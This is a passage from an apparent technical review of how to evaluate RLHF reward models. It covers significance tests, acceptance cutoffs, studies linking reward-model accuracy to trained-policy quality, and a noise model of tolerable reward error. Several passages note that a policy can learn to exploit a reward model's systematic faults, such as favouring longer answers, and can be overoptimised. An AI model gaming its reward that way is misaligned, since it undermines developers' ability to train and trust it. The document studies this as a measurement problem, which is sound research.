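Suppose the new model scores 77% and the old one 75% on the same 1,000 pairs. If exactly one model is right on 100 of those pairs, the new one on 60 and the old one on 40, z is 2.0 and the improvement is just significant. If exactly one is right on 300 pairs, split 160 to 140, z is 1.2 and the improvement could easily be due to chance. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a developer who reports only accuracies leaves out the counts needed to tell whether the improvement is significant.

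### Several pairs from one prompt

The formulas so far assume independent pairs. Test sets often break this assumption by drawing several pairs from each prompt, and a reward model that misunderstands a prompt is likely to misrank several of them. If each prompt supplies m pairs and the correlation between results on the same prompt is ρ, then

effective number of pairs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Frick and colleagues' automatically graded test uses five pairs from each set of answers and up to 512 sets per benchmark, for a total of up to 2,560 pairs. If results on pairs from the same set had a correlation of 0.2, an illustrative figure, 2,560 pairs would give about as much information as 1,420 independent ones, and the 95% interval at 75% accuracy would widen from ±1.7 to ±2.3 points. A developer can account for the correlation without guessing its size by resampling whole prompts at random many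 times and calculating the interval from the resulting accuracies.

Pairs judged by the same person may also be related. This matters less in Frick and colleagues' human-preference test, where 6,120 people cast 16,038 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

### Testing many checkpoints on one set

Luck inflates the best candidate's score less when the candidates make similar errors. If ten checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 75% and their errors were unrelated, the best score on the same 1,000 pairs would average about 77.1%. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller. If any two of them differ on 10% of the pairs, the best score averages about 76.1%. Luck alone still adds one point, as much as Stiennon and colleagues gained from doubling their training data.

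A team whose reward model fails may adjust it and test again, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If the true accuracy stays exactly at the cutoff and each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is 40%.

A separate test set removes this luck only the first time the developer uses it, so each further attempt needs fresh labels. Frick and colleagues say they can collect new votes at any time from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. A new set would also mostly solve the problem of test pairs leaking into training data.

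### Agreement with people as the cutoff

The most intuitive rule is to require a reward model to agree with labellers as often as they agree with one another. It adjusts automatically to the difficulty of the task, so nobody has to guess the ceiling. Stiennon and colleagues collected the figures needed to apply it to their 6.7-billion-parameter summary model:

| Held-out pairs | Reward model | People |
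|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| A summary against a labeller's small improvement of it | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| The same kind of improvement, where it shortened the summary | 62.6% | 76.4% |

On the first two sets, the reward model comes within about a point of the human figure, and most developers would accept it. On the third, it falls nearly 14 points short because it scores longer summaries higher. This fault barely shows in the overall comparison but is clear on a set of pairs built to test for it.

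Human agreement is also a rather low cutoff. When labellers agree on 66.9% of news summaries, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy against their labels could be as high as 79%. Careless labelling lowers agreement further, so a developer who hires worse labellers will find the cutoff easier to pass.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the comparison with people into a formal acceptance rule, called the alternative annotator test. They designed it for language models that act as judges, but developers can also apply it to a scalar reward model if they convert its scores into choices between answers. The test requires at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

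The developer sets aside one annotator at a time and measures, on each item, what share of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the model. The annotator who was set aside gets a score in the same way. The developer then works out how often the model's score is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. The model beats that annotator if

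model's rate > annotator's rate − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for making several comparisons, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Although the test is statistically rigorous, its result depends heavily on the allowance ε, which someone has to choose. Suppose that on 100 items the annotator scores higher on 18, the model scores higher on 12 and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the rates are 88% for the annotator and 82% for the model. With ε = 0.2 the model beats this annotator despite being somewhat worse (p = 0.006), but with ε = 0.1 it doesn't (p = 0.23). In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly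 every dataset once ε exceeded 0.3, and nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05.

On MT-Bench, none of the six models passed without worked examples in the prompt, even with ε = 0.2. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, slightly above the 66% agreement among the experts, so a developer who compared only these two percentages would have accepted it. Failing the test doesn't prove that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the experts, because each item had only about two expert labels and disagreement among annotators makes it harder for any model to pass.

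A model can also pass the test too easily when one label dominates. In SummEval, a dataset of summary ratings, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B passed on that measure because it also gave the top score very often, although its ratings across the whole dataset correlated only 0.12 with the human ratings. Pairwise preferences largely avoid this problem if the developer randomises the order of the two answers.

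Most preference datasets can't support the test anyway, because different people label different pairs. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for this situation. It needs at least three labels per item but not the same three people throughout. A program repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, swaps one of them for the model's label and compares agreement before and after. The model passes if the swap doesn't lower agreement by more than a set margin, in at least 95% of the resamples. With three labels per item the margin is

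margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

On MultiPref, where human agreement is 0.28, the margin is 0.07. Swapping in labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12, a drop of more than twice the margin.

Omar and colleagues could check their rule on one image dataset with known correct answers. The rule passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. That is encouraging, but people agree strongly on those images. When labels are very noisy, the margin becomes so wide that a model answering at random can pass, as happened in simulations when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that.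 They also acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect a bias that the model shares with the labelers.

### Improvement on the previous reward model

A team that already has a working reward model can require the next one to beat it, using McNemar's test on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Because both models are scored against the same labels, the team doesn't need to know the highest accuracy the noisy labels allow. Random label errors make an improvement harder to detect but don't favour either model. However, if the first model was poor, the next one can pass the test and still be poor.

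Some teams may prefer to accept a new reward model that isn't significantly worse, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. They should keep comparing new models with the original, because if each release may score one point lower than the one before, ten releases can lose ten points without breaking the rule.

### A minimum for every category

An average can conceal a category where the reward model is useless, and some experiments suggest that the weakest category is a good predictor of policy quality. The cleaned HH-RLHF sets show how much an average can hide:

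| Reward model | Harmless | Helpful, base | Helpful, online | Helpful, rejection | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | 25.4% | 65.7% | 62.1% | 46.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | 71.4% | 64.2% | 69.1% | 72.2% |
| Starling-7B | 75.8% | 79.5% | 64.8% | 69.4% | 78.2% |
| Starling-34B | 77.3% | 80.5% | 74.0% | 79.4% | 80.2% |

A 70% cutoff would admit three of these four reward models if applied only to the mixed set, but only Starling-34B if applied to every set separately. On one of the helpfulness sets, Beaver-7B scores the less helpful response higher three times out of four, so a policy trained on its scores would probably learn to be unhelpful on that kind of prompt.

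Category minimums are harder to apply because each category has fewer pairs than the whole set. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy is 77% in each of a test's seven categories, each category has 300 pairs, and the model must score at least 75% in every one. It will probably pass any given category, but it will pass all seven a little under a quarter of the time. A developer who wants category minimums therefore needs either many more labels or minimums set well below the desired accuracy. Lower minimums are often good enough, since their purpose is to catch severe failures like Beaver's 25%.

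### The point where more labels stop paying

It makes economic sense to stop collecting training labels when the next batch would add too little accuracy to justify its cost, but a typical held-out set is too small to measure the gain from each batch. If doubling the training data adds 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and the old and new reward models differ on 10% of test pairs, detecting the gain takes about 5,100 test pairs (again with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success). The developer could spend more on these test labels than on the additional training labels.

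Fitting a curve through many training runs works better because it pools their results. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and estimated the gain per doubling from the overall trend. A flat curve doesn't show that the reward model is good enough. The reward model may have reached the ceiling, but it's also possible that the network is too small or the labels share a bias.

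### Calibration against past policy-training runs

The remaining option is to base the cutoff on policies that have already been trained. A developer who has trained policies with several reward models can compare each reward model's held-out accuracy with the quality of the policy it produced, then set the cutoff at the accuracy where policies began to turn out well. Frick and colleagues designed their benchmark on this principle. They trained the same language model with different reward models and had people compare the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena. They then checked which of 12 measurements on the reward models, across 12 domains, best matched the human votes. They wanted to find useful measurements rather than set a cutoff, but the same data could be used for both.

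This is the only one of these rules based on how the policy turns out, so I expect most developers would prefer it if they had enough compute, but it requires many training runs. If five reward models scored above 75% and all five produced good policies, the true success rate above that cutoff could still be as low as 55% (the 95% lower confidence limit). To show that the rate is at least 90% at the same confidence level, a developer would need 29 successes in a row. At the 320 GPU-days that Stiennon and colleagues used for their larger policy, 29 runs would take nearly 9,300 GPU-days, and the result might not hold for a different policy or a new kind of prompt.

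## How well does reward-model accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy moderately well. More accurate reward models usually produce better policies, but when two models' accuracies are only a few points apart, the less accurate one often produces the better policy. The correlation is stronger for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning, and it depends a good deal on which answers the developer uses to test the reward model.

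Researchers study the connection by optimising the same initial policy against several reward models and checking whether the most accurate ones gave the best policies. To get reward models of different accuracy, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, deliberately corrupted the training labels. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used reward models that had trained for different numbers of steps. Frick and colleagues took reward models that were already public, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compares reward models trained on labels from different sources. The studies also used different policies, optimisers and judges of quality:

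| Study | Difference between reward models | Initial policy | Optimiser | Judge of policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Share of training labels flipped | Llama 3 8B | Best-of-n and PPO | A gold reward model |
| Frick and colleagues | Nine public models | Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | Users of Chatbot Arena |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Source of the labels | PaLM 2 XS | REINFORCE | Human raters |
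| Chen and colleagues | Number of training steps | T5, three sizes | PPO | Three other reward models |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They then optimised the same policy against each reward model, once with best-of-n and once with PPO.

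The experiment used each of ten reward models in turn as the gold model and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it. This gave 90 combinations of gold and learned reward models from only ten policies per optimiser. Accuracy here is how often the learned reward model agrees with the gold one on pairs from RewardBench.

Because the gold models score answers on different scales, Wen and colleagues couldn't compare regrets directly. They used a normalised drop ratio instead:

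normalised drop ratio = [J(learned) − J(initial)] / [J(gold) − J(initial)]

J is the average gold score of a policy's answers. J(learned) is for the policy optimised against the learned reward model, J(gold) is for the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings, and J(initial) is for the policy before optimisation. If J(initial) is 5, J(gold) is 8 and J(learned) is 6.5, the ratio is (6.5 − 5) / (8 − 5), or 0.5. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 1 means the policy trained on the learned reward model scores as well as the gold-trained one, 0 means it hasn't improved, and a negative ratio means it has become worse.

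They compared accuracy with this ratio in four ways:

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, so it also depends on how close the points lie to a straight line.

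Kendall's tau is easier to use in practice. It is the share of comparisons in which the rankings by accuracy and by policy quality agree, minus the share in which they disagree. A tau of 0.656 means that the higher accuracy went with the better policy in about 83% of comparisons. For PPO, the figure is about 73%.

The mean reciprocal rank measures how well accuracy works for picking one reward model, the decision developers most often face. For each gold model, the most accurate of the other nine reward models scores 1 if its policy came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Over ten gold models, the average was 0.633 with best-of-n and 0.517 with PPO. Picking one of the nine at random would average 0.31, so accuracy helps. But these averages imply that the most accurate reward model produced the best policy at most five times out of ten with best-of-n, and at most four times with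 PPO.

Best-of-n is probably more predictable than PPO because it only selects among answers the initial policy already gives. Wen and colleagues found more extreme results with PPO, including when the reward models had similar accuracies.

Wen and colleagues ran their main PPO experiments without a KL penalty, which is unusual. When they added one, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.484 with no penalty to 0.669 at a penalty of 0.05, then dropped to 0.627 at 0.10. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.375, so adding the penalty made accuracy a better predictor of the overall ranking but a worse predictor of which policy ranked first. These figures are rough, because the main results give 0.610 for the same reward models, also with no penalty, and the paper does not explain the difference from 0.484.

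Real reward models may also be harder to judge by accuracy, because flipping labels at random mostly adds random errors, and all ten reward models shared a starting network and a dataset. Reward models from different developers can have quite different systematic faults, such as scoring long answers too highly, which the policy can learn to exploit. When Wen and colleagues tested public reward models, using best-of-32 sampling and GPT-4o as the judge, they again found a positive relationship with plenty of scatter.

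### Nine public reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues had people judge the policies. They sampled 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them all with nine reward models. For each prompt, they used a reward model's top-scored answer as the chosen answer and the answer at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected answer. They used the same ranks for all nine reward models, so the datasets differed only because the reward models scored the answers differently. They then trained one policy on each dataset with DPO.

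Over six days in September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes between pairs of anonymous models, including the nine policies and the initial one. The table puts the Arena scores beside each reward model's accuracy on the separate set of human votes in the benchmark:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Arena score of policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
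| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (initial policy) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
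| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Four of the nine policies scored clearly above the initial policy, with intervals that don't overlap with its own. Four others scored slightly below it, by too little to show that training had made them worse. The largest gain was a modest 38 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of votes.

Accuracy and Arena score in the table have a Pearson correlation of about 0.71, largely because the two Athene models rank first and second on both measures. Among the other seven models, the correlation is only about 0.28. OffsetBias and Nemotron have almost the same accuracy, but their policies' Arena scores differ by 28 points.

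A developer who set the cutoff at 62% accuracy would accept four of these reward models, three of which clearly improved the policy. Lowering the cutoff to 60% would add two more that produced no clear improvement and would still exclude OffsetBias, which did produce one. Any cutoff low enough to accept all four successful reward models would also accept most of the unsuccessful ones.

Answer length is part of the problem. A rule that prefers the longer answer scored 59.8% on the same human votes, higher than OffsetBias, Nemotron or the larger Skywork model. On the votes where the shorter answer won, the rule was right only 6% of the time, while OffsetBias was right 54% of the time. Although their overall accuracies are nearly equal, training on the rule would almost certainly produce a very different policy from training on OffsetBias.

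The correlation of 0.71 is also imprecise because it comes from only nine reward models, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. All the results come from one initial policy and one optimiser, DPO. Because DPO trains on answers sampled in advance, it gives the policy less chance than PPO does to find and exploit the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues say their findings still need checking with other training methods.

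### Benchmark scores that point the wrong way

In the same experiment, reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Selection partly explains the negative correlation. Frick and colleagues chose popular, recent reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their comparison excluded models that did badly on it. Among high scorers, most of the remaining differences in score may reflect how well each reward model suits that particular benchmark. The correlation could therefore be negative among top-scoring models even if RewardBench reliably identified very bad ones.

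A benchmark's answer pairs may also be unrepresentative of the answers a reward model scores during policy training. Frick and colleagues point out that benchmark builders often create the worse answer artificially, by altering a good one or changing the prompt. During training, the reward model scores natural answers from one policy, which may be much more alike.

### When the less accurate reward model wins

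*RLAIF vs. RLHF* contains the clearest reversal with human judges. It describes two summarisation reward models trained on labels from the same language model, which judged the summary pairs using a different prompt for each reward model. One prompt only asked which summary was better, while the other gave detailed criteria and told the model to reason first.

| | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
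|---|---|---|
| AI labels' agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human labels | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Policy's win rate over supervised fine-tuning | 63% | 67% |

In a direct comparison, raters preferred the policy from the less accurate reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for output length. This ranking matched the quality of the training labels rather than the accuracy of the reward models. But the comparison covers only one pair of policies on one task, and repeating the training with different random seeds might have changed the order. The result therefore shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

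The paper's main comparison covers three tasks and sets reward models trained on human labels against reward models trained on AI labels. The human-trained ones were more accurate every time:

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 79.3% | 74.2% | Each preferred 50% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | AI-label policy preferred 52% of the time |
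| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | Harmless answers: 76% for human labels, 88% for AI labels |

On helpful dialogue, an eight-point advantage in reward-model accuracy made no detectable difference to the quality of the trained policy, and on harmless dialogue the less accurate reward model produced the safer policy. However, the accuracy test somewhat favoured the reward model trained on human labels, because the held-out labels came from the same source. That model could score well partly by learning the labellers' habits, which might not help its policy satisfy the new raters who judged it. Accuracy is a better basis for comparing reward models whose training labels came from the same source.

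A much less accurate reward model was still useful. It was trained on labels from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three labelling models, and had an accuracy of 66.4%. Raters preferred its policy to supervised fine-tuning 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy from the reward model with 74.2% accuracy. The difference was not statistically significant, and both win rates were 59% after adjustment for length.

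How the researchers chose the final policies may have reduced such differences. From each training run they took four checkpoints with high reward scores, had a language model compare their answers with the initial policy's, and read about a dozen examples themselves before picking one. This is sensible, but it can select a checkpoint from before a poor reward model damaged the policy, which makes the reward model's accuracy seem less important.

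### The accuracy paradox

Chen and colleagues claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained T5 models, which have fewer than a billion parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Their accuracy on right-or-wrong classifications ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality, and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model with accuracy in the middle of the range.

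They explain this pattern by saying that the most accurate reward models overfit. That is possible, but several features of the experiment could also produce it.

The judges were themselves reward models, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, barely higher than those of the best reward models used in training. When a policy scored higher with one of these judges, its answers may have been better, or they may have had features that the judge wrongly rewarded. Human ratings of even a few dozen policies would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

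Chen and colleagues also looked for the single best policy across many runs. If most of the reward models had moderate accuracy, the best policy would probably come from one of them even if accuracy made no difference, because there were more of them. The results are presented as surfaces fitted over accuracy and training steps, without a correlation coefficient that could show whether accuracy made a difference.

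More training also changes the size and spread of a reward model's scores, which affect how quickly a policy learns. For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable scores than the most accurate one. For factuality, its scores were higher but less variable, and for completeness, Chen and colleagues describe them as lower on average and more variable. They interpret each pattern as suited to its task, but because the patterns differ, it is hard to predict what a new task would need.

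The results come from one dataset, one small family of policies and one reward-model architecture, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. They are a good reason not to assume that the last few points of accuracy always help, but weak evidence for deliberately choosing a less accurate reward model.

### Which accuracy tests predict best

A developer can make accuracy somewhat more predictive by choosing the test pairs well. The effect of prompt choice is clearest for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues found that policy quality on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. A reward model's good score on chat is therefore weak evidence that it can pick the right solution to an equation.

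With PPO, this advantage disappeared. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.15 with the PPO policies' quality on mathematics, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during training because they all update the same weights. Even so, they found that PPO results became harder to predict as they rewrote more of the test prompts, so a developer should still test on the prompts that matter.

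How well accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the quality of the answers in the test pairs. In one experiment, researchers ranked many answers to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n set a middling answer against a poor one, while those for PPO set one of the best answers against a middling one. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy harder towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model has to distinguish between good answers for more of the training run. A team that plans to use PPO should therefore include many test pairs in which both answers are decent.

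One would expect it to help if the test answers came from the model being trained, but the evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues compared RewardBench's original answers, which came from many models, with answers sampled only from Llama 3 8B, the initial policy:

| Source of test answers | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mix | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.648 |

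Using the initial policy's answers made the test worse for best-of-n and slightly better for PPO. The policy gives different answers late in training, so this comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from testing on those.

Another option is to collect more than two answers per prompt. Five answers give ten pairs per prompt. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, using five answers raised the Spearman correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the ordinary variation between randomly drawn two-answer tests. Wen and colleagues also tried several other statistics on the same five answers. The best, a rank-correlation coefficient called ξ, reached 0.677 for best-of-n and 0.688 for PPO, only slightly higher than plain accuracy.

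Calibration was a much worse predictor of policy quality. A well-calibrated reward model is right, for example, 70% of the time on pairs where its score gap implies 70% confidence. The usual measure of calibration error correlated with policy quality at only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

Collecting more answers per prompt also requires more labels. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy human comparisons and kept the total number of comparisons fixed. More answers per prompt still helped with best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded when that total was small. They found no significant benefit with PPO.

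### Averages, rankings and reasons

The experiment with human votes also let Frick and colleagues compare accuracy with measures of a reward model's other abilities. One such ability is ranking language models. If a reward model scores the answers of 20 well-known models and puts those models in the same order as people do, it would seem to share people's preferences.

How well a reward model ranked models predicted almost nothing about the quality of the policy trained with it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model in the training experiment, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking. It also had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual pairs, 56.6%, and the policy trained with it did no better than the initial one. A reward model can rank models well while being wrong about a large share of individual answers,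 because averaging over hundreds of answers cancels many of its mistakes. Policy training uses the individual scores, so it doesn't benefit from that averaging.

Accuracy on individual pairs predicted the trained policy's quality better than the other measures based on human votes and all the measures based on automatically checked answers. Among the automatically checked measures, the mathematics test was the best predictor.

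Frick and colleagues improved the prediction further by focusing on each reward model's weak categories. They divided the human votes into six categories, including hard prompts, coding and mathematics, and rescaled the accuracies in each so that easy categories didn't count for more than difficult ones. They then tried basing each reward model's overall score on its strongest, typical or weakest categories. Correlation with the Arena scores was highest, at 0.80, when they used a value near the model's lowest rescaled accuracy.

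Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category, however well the reward model does elsewhere. This is plausible and supports setting a minimum for each category as well as for the average. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they tried many combinations of measure and category on only nine policies, and the best of many combinations will look good partly by luck.

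When reward models write out reasons for their verdicts, those reasons can be checked too. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.366 between label accuracy and policy results for reward models whose accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%. A score that also checked the stated reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy results. Accuracies that close together can predict very little, but the other score's high correlation for the same models suggests that some of them were picking the right answer for the wrong reasons.

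### Matching the reward model to the policy

An accurate reward model can still be a poor match for a particular policy. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with best-of-n results. For PPO, they describe the benchmark as a helpful signal, but when the reward model and the policy came from different language model families, the trained policy could be much worse than the reward model's accuracy suggested.

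This limits how widely a published cutoff could apply. Even if 75% accuracy were enough for one policy, a developer with a policy from another model family might need a different reward model.

The results with DPO fit this pattern loosely. Frick and colleagues trained a Llama policy with several reward models, four of which produced policies that scored below the initial one. Three of those four came from other model families (Gemma, InternLM2 and Nemotron), but the fourth was a Llama model, and the smaller InternLM2 model improved the policy.

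A mismatch between the base models of the policy and the reward model isn't always harmful. In Liu and colleagues' Skywork experiments, the best policy built on Qwen was trained with a reward model built on Llama, ahead of one trained with a smaller reward model built on Qwen. The Llama reward model was the most accurate of the four by a wide margin, so its accuracy may have outweighed any loss from the mismatch. Developers can't assume that accuracy will always do so, which is a good reason to follow Malik and colleagues' advice and retrain a promising reward model in their own set-up.

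### Large and small differences in accuracy

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they covered very different ranges of accuracy. A correlation depends on how much the reward models differ as well as on how useful accuracy is. If accuracy and policy quality have a correlation r across a wide range of reward models, and a researcher studies a narrower range, the expected correlation is

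narrow-range correlation = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

where u is the spread of accuracies in the narrow group divided by the spread in the wide one. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter throughout. Starting from a correlation of 0.75:

| Spread of accuracies (u) | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Full range | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.49 |
| A quarter | 0.27 |

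When a developer is comparing a few strong reward models, accuracy probably predicts policy quality much less well than studies covering a wide range of accuracies suggest. Sampling error makes this worse, since even with 1,000 test pairs it can be as large as the differences in accuracy between the models.

Wen and colleagues measured the correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy quality in two sets of reward models. They varied the network size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the first set, and varied only the amount of training data in the second. The correlation was much lower in the second set, and they suggest this was because those reward models had such similar accuracies.

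A narrow range of accuracies only partly explains a weak correlation. Removing the two Athene models from the comparison by Frick and colleagues cuts the spread of accuracies by about a third. The range-restriction formula predicts that the correlation should then fall from 0.71 to about 0.55, but it falls to 0.28. With only seven reward models left, chance could account for the rest of the drop, but so could differences in length bias, model family or the spread of the scores. The eight-point accuracy gap on helpful dialogue in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* made no visible difference to the trained policy, even though it is larger than most of the gaps developers have to judge.

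On balance, accuracy separates poor reward models from good ones better than it ranks the good ones. Liu and colleagues' four reward models differed widely in accuracy, and the policies trained on them ranked in the same order. When candidates are within three or four points of one another, there is little evidence for preferring the most accurate. A developer would do better to use the cutoff to remove weak candidates, then compare the rest by having people judge answers from best-of-n sampling or short training runs.

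## How much reward error can policy training tolerate?

The only natural cutoff is the point where the reward is no more accurate than a coin flip. Above that accuracy, the gains from training get smaller or slower as errors increase, at a rate that depends on the kind of error. Policy training can tolerate a lot of random error, but a rare error that the policy learns to exploit can ruin it.

### Normally distributed errors

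Wen and colleagues worked through the simplest case, in which

learned reward = true reward + noise

Both terms on the right follow normal distributions, and the noise is independent of the true reward. Suppose that across answers to a prompt the true reward has standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation t. The correlation between learned and true reward is then

ρ = s / √(s² + t²)

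To get from ρ to pairwise accuracy A, take two random answers and consider the gap between their scores. The true gap and the learned gap are also normal, with the same correlation ρ, so on a standard scale

true gap = X

learned gap = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Y

where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Now plot (X, Y) as a point on a plane. It is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The true gap changes sign at one line through the origin, the learned gap changes sign at another, and the angle between the two lines is arccos ρ. The reward model misranks the pair when the point falls in either of the two wedges with that angle, so

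error rate = arccos(ρ) / π

and therefore

ρ = cos(π × error rate) = sin(π(A − 1/2))

Wen and colleagues left accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but the exact formula describes the same relationship.

The correlation ρ is also the share of the possible gain that best-of-n sampling obtains. Let m be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.77 for n = 16). The answer with the highest learned reward scores m√(s² + t²) above average. Part of that lead is lucky noise, and only a fraction s² / (s² + t²), or ρ², is true reward. The expected gain in true reward is therefore

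ρ² × m√(s² + t²) = ρ × m × s

A perfect reward model would gain m × s, so the learned one gets a share ρ of that, whatever the value of n.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the perfect model's gain (ρ) | True reward per unit of learned reward (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 31% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 59% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 71% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 81% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.90 |

The last column shows the quantity Wen and colleagues calculated. At 75% accuracy, a policy whose learned reward has risen by two points has actually improved by one point.

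The curve is smooth and has no natural cutoff. One more percentage point of accuracy raises the share of the gain by about 2.5 points when accuracy is near 70%, and by about 1 point when it is near 90%. A developer can choose a cutoff from the curve only after deciding how much of the gain to require. Getting half the gain takes 67% accuracy, and getting 90% of it takes 86%.

Sampling more answers can also make up for errors. In this model, a reward model with 80% accuracy choosing among 16 answers does as well as one with 75% accuracy choosing among about 28, or one with 70% accuracy choosing among about 80. The tolerable error rate therefore depends partly on how much compute the developer can use.

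The accuracy used in the formula should be measured against the true ranking, not against noisy labels. If random label errors lower a true accuracy of 83% to an observed 72%, using the observed figure would put the share of the gain at 64% when it is actually 86%.

Real reward models don't follow the curve closely. Wen and colleagues compared it with their own best-of-n results, using up to 1,280 answers per prompt, and found clear outliers. They suggest that the learned rewards contained more than independent noise. The independent-noise model also can't produce overoptimisation, because its expected true reward always rises with n. Its percentages are best read as the effect of errors that are only independent noise.

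### Youden's index

A verifier's two kinds of error need separate rates. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Youden's index is the difference between them:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts all answers or rejects all answers, because such a verifier doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

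The ordinary error rate can rank a worse verifier above a better one. Suppose that 90% of a policy's answers are wrong. One verifier passes 20% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and another passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Their error rates are 17% and 19%, so an 18% cutoff would accept only the first. But the second has a much higher J (the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones), at 0.7 compared with 0.1.

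In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how J affects training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers each answer's probability.

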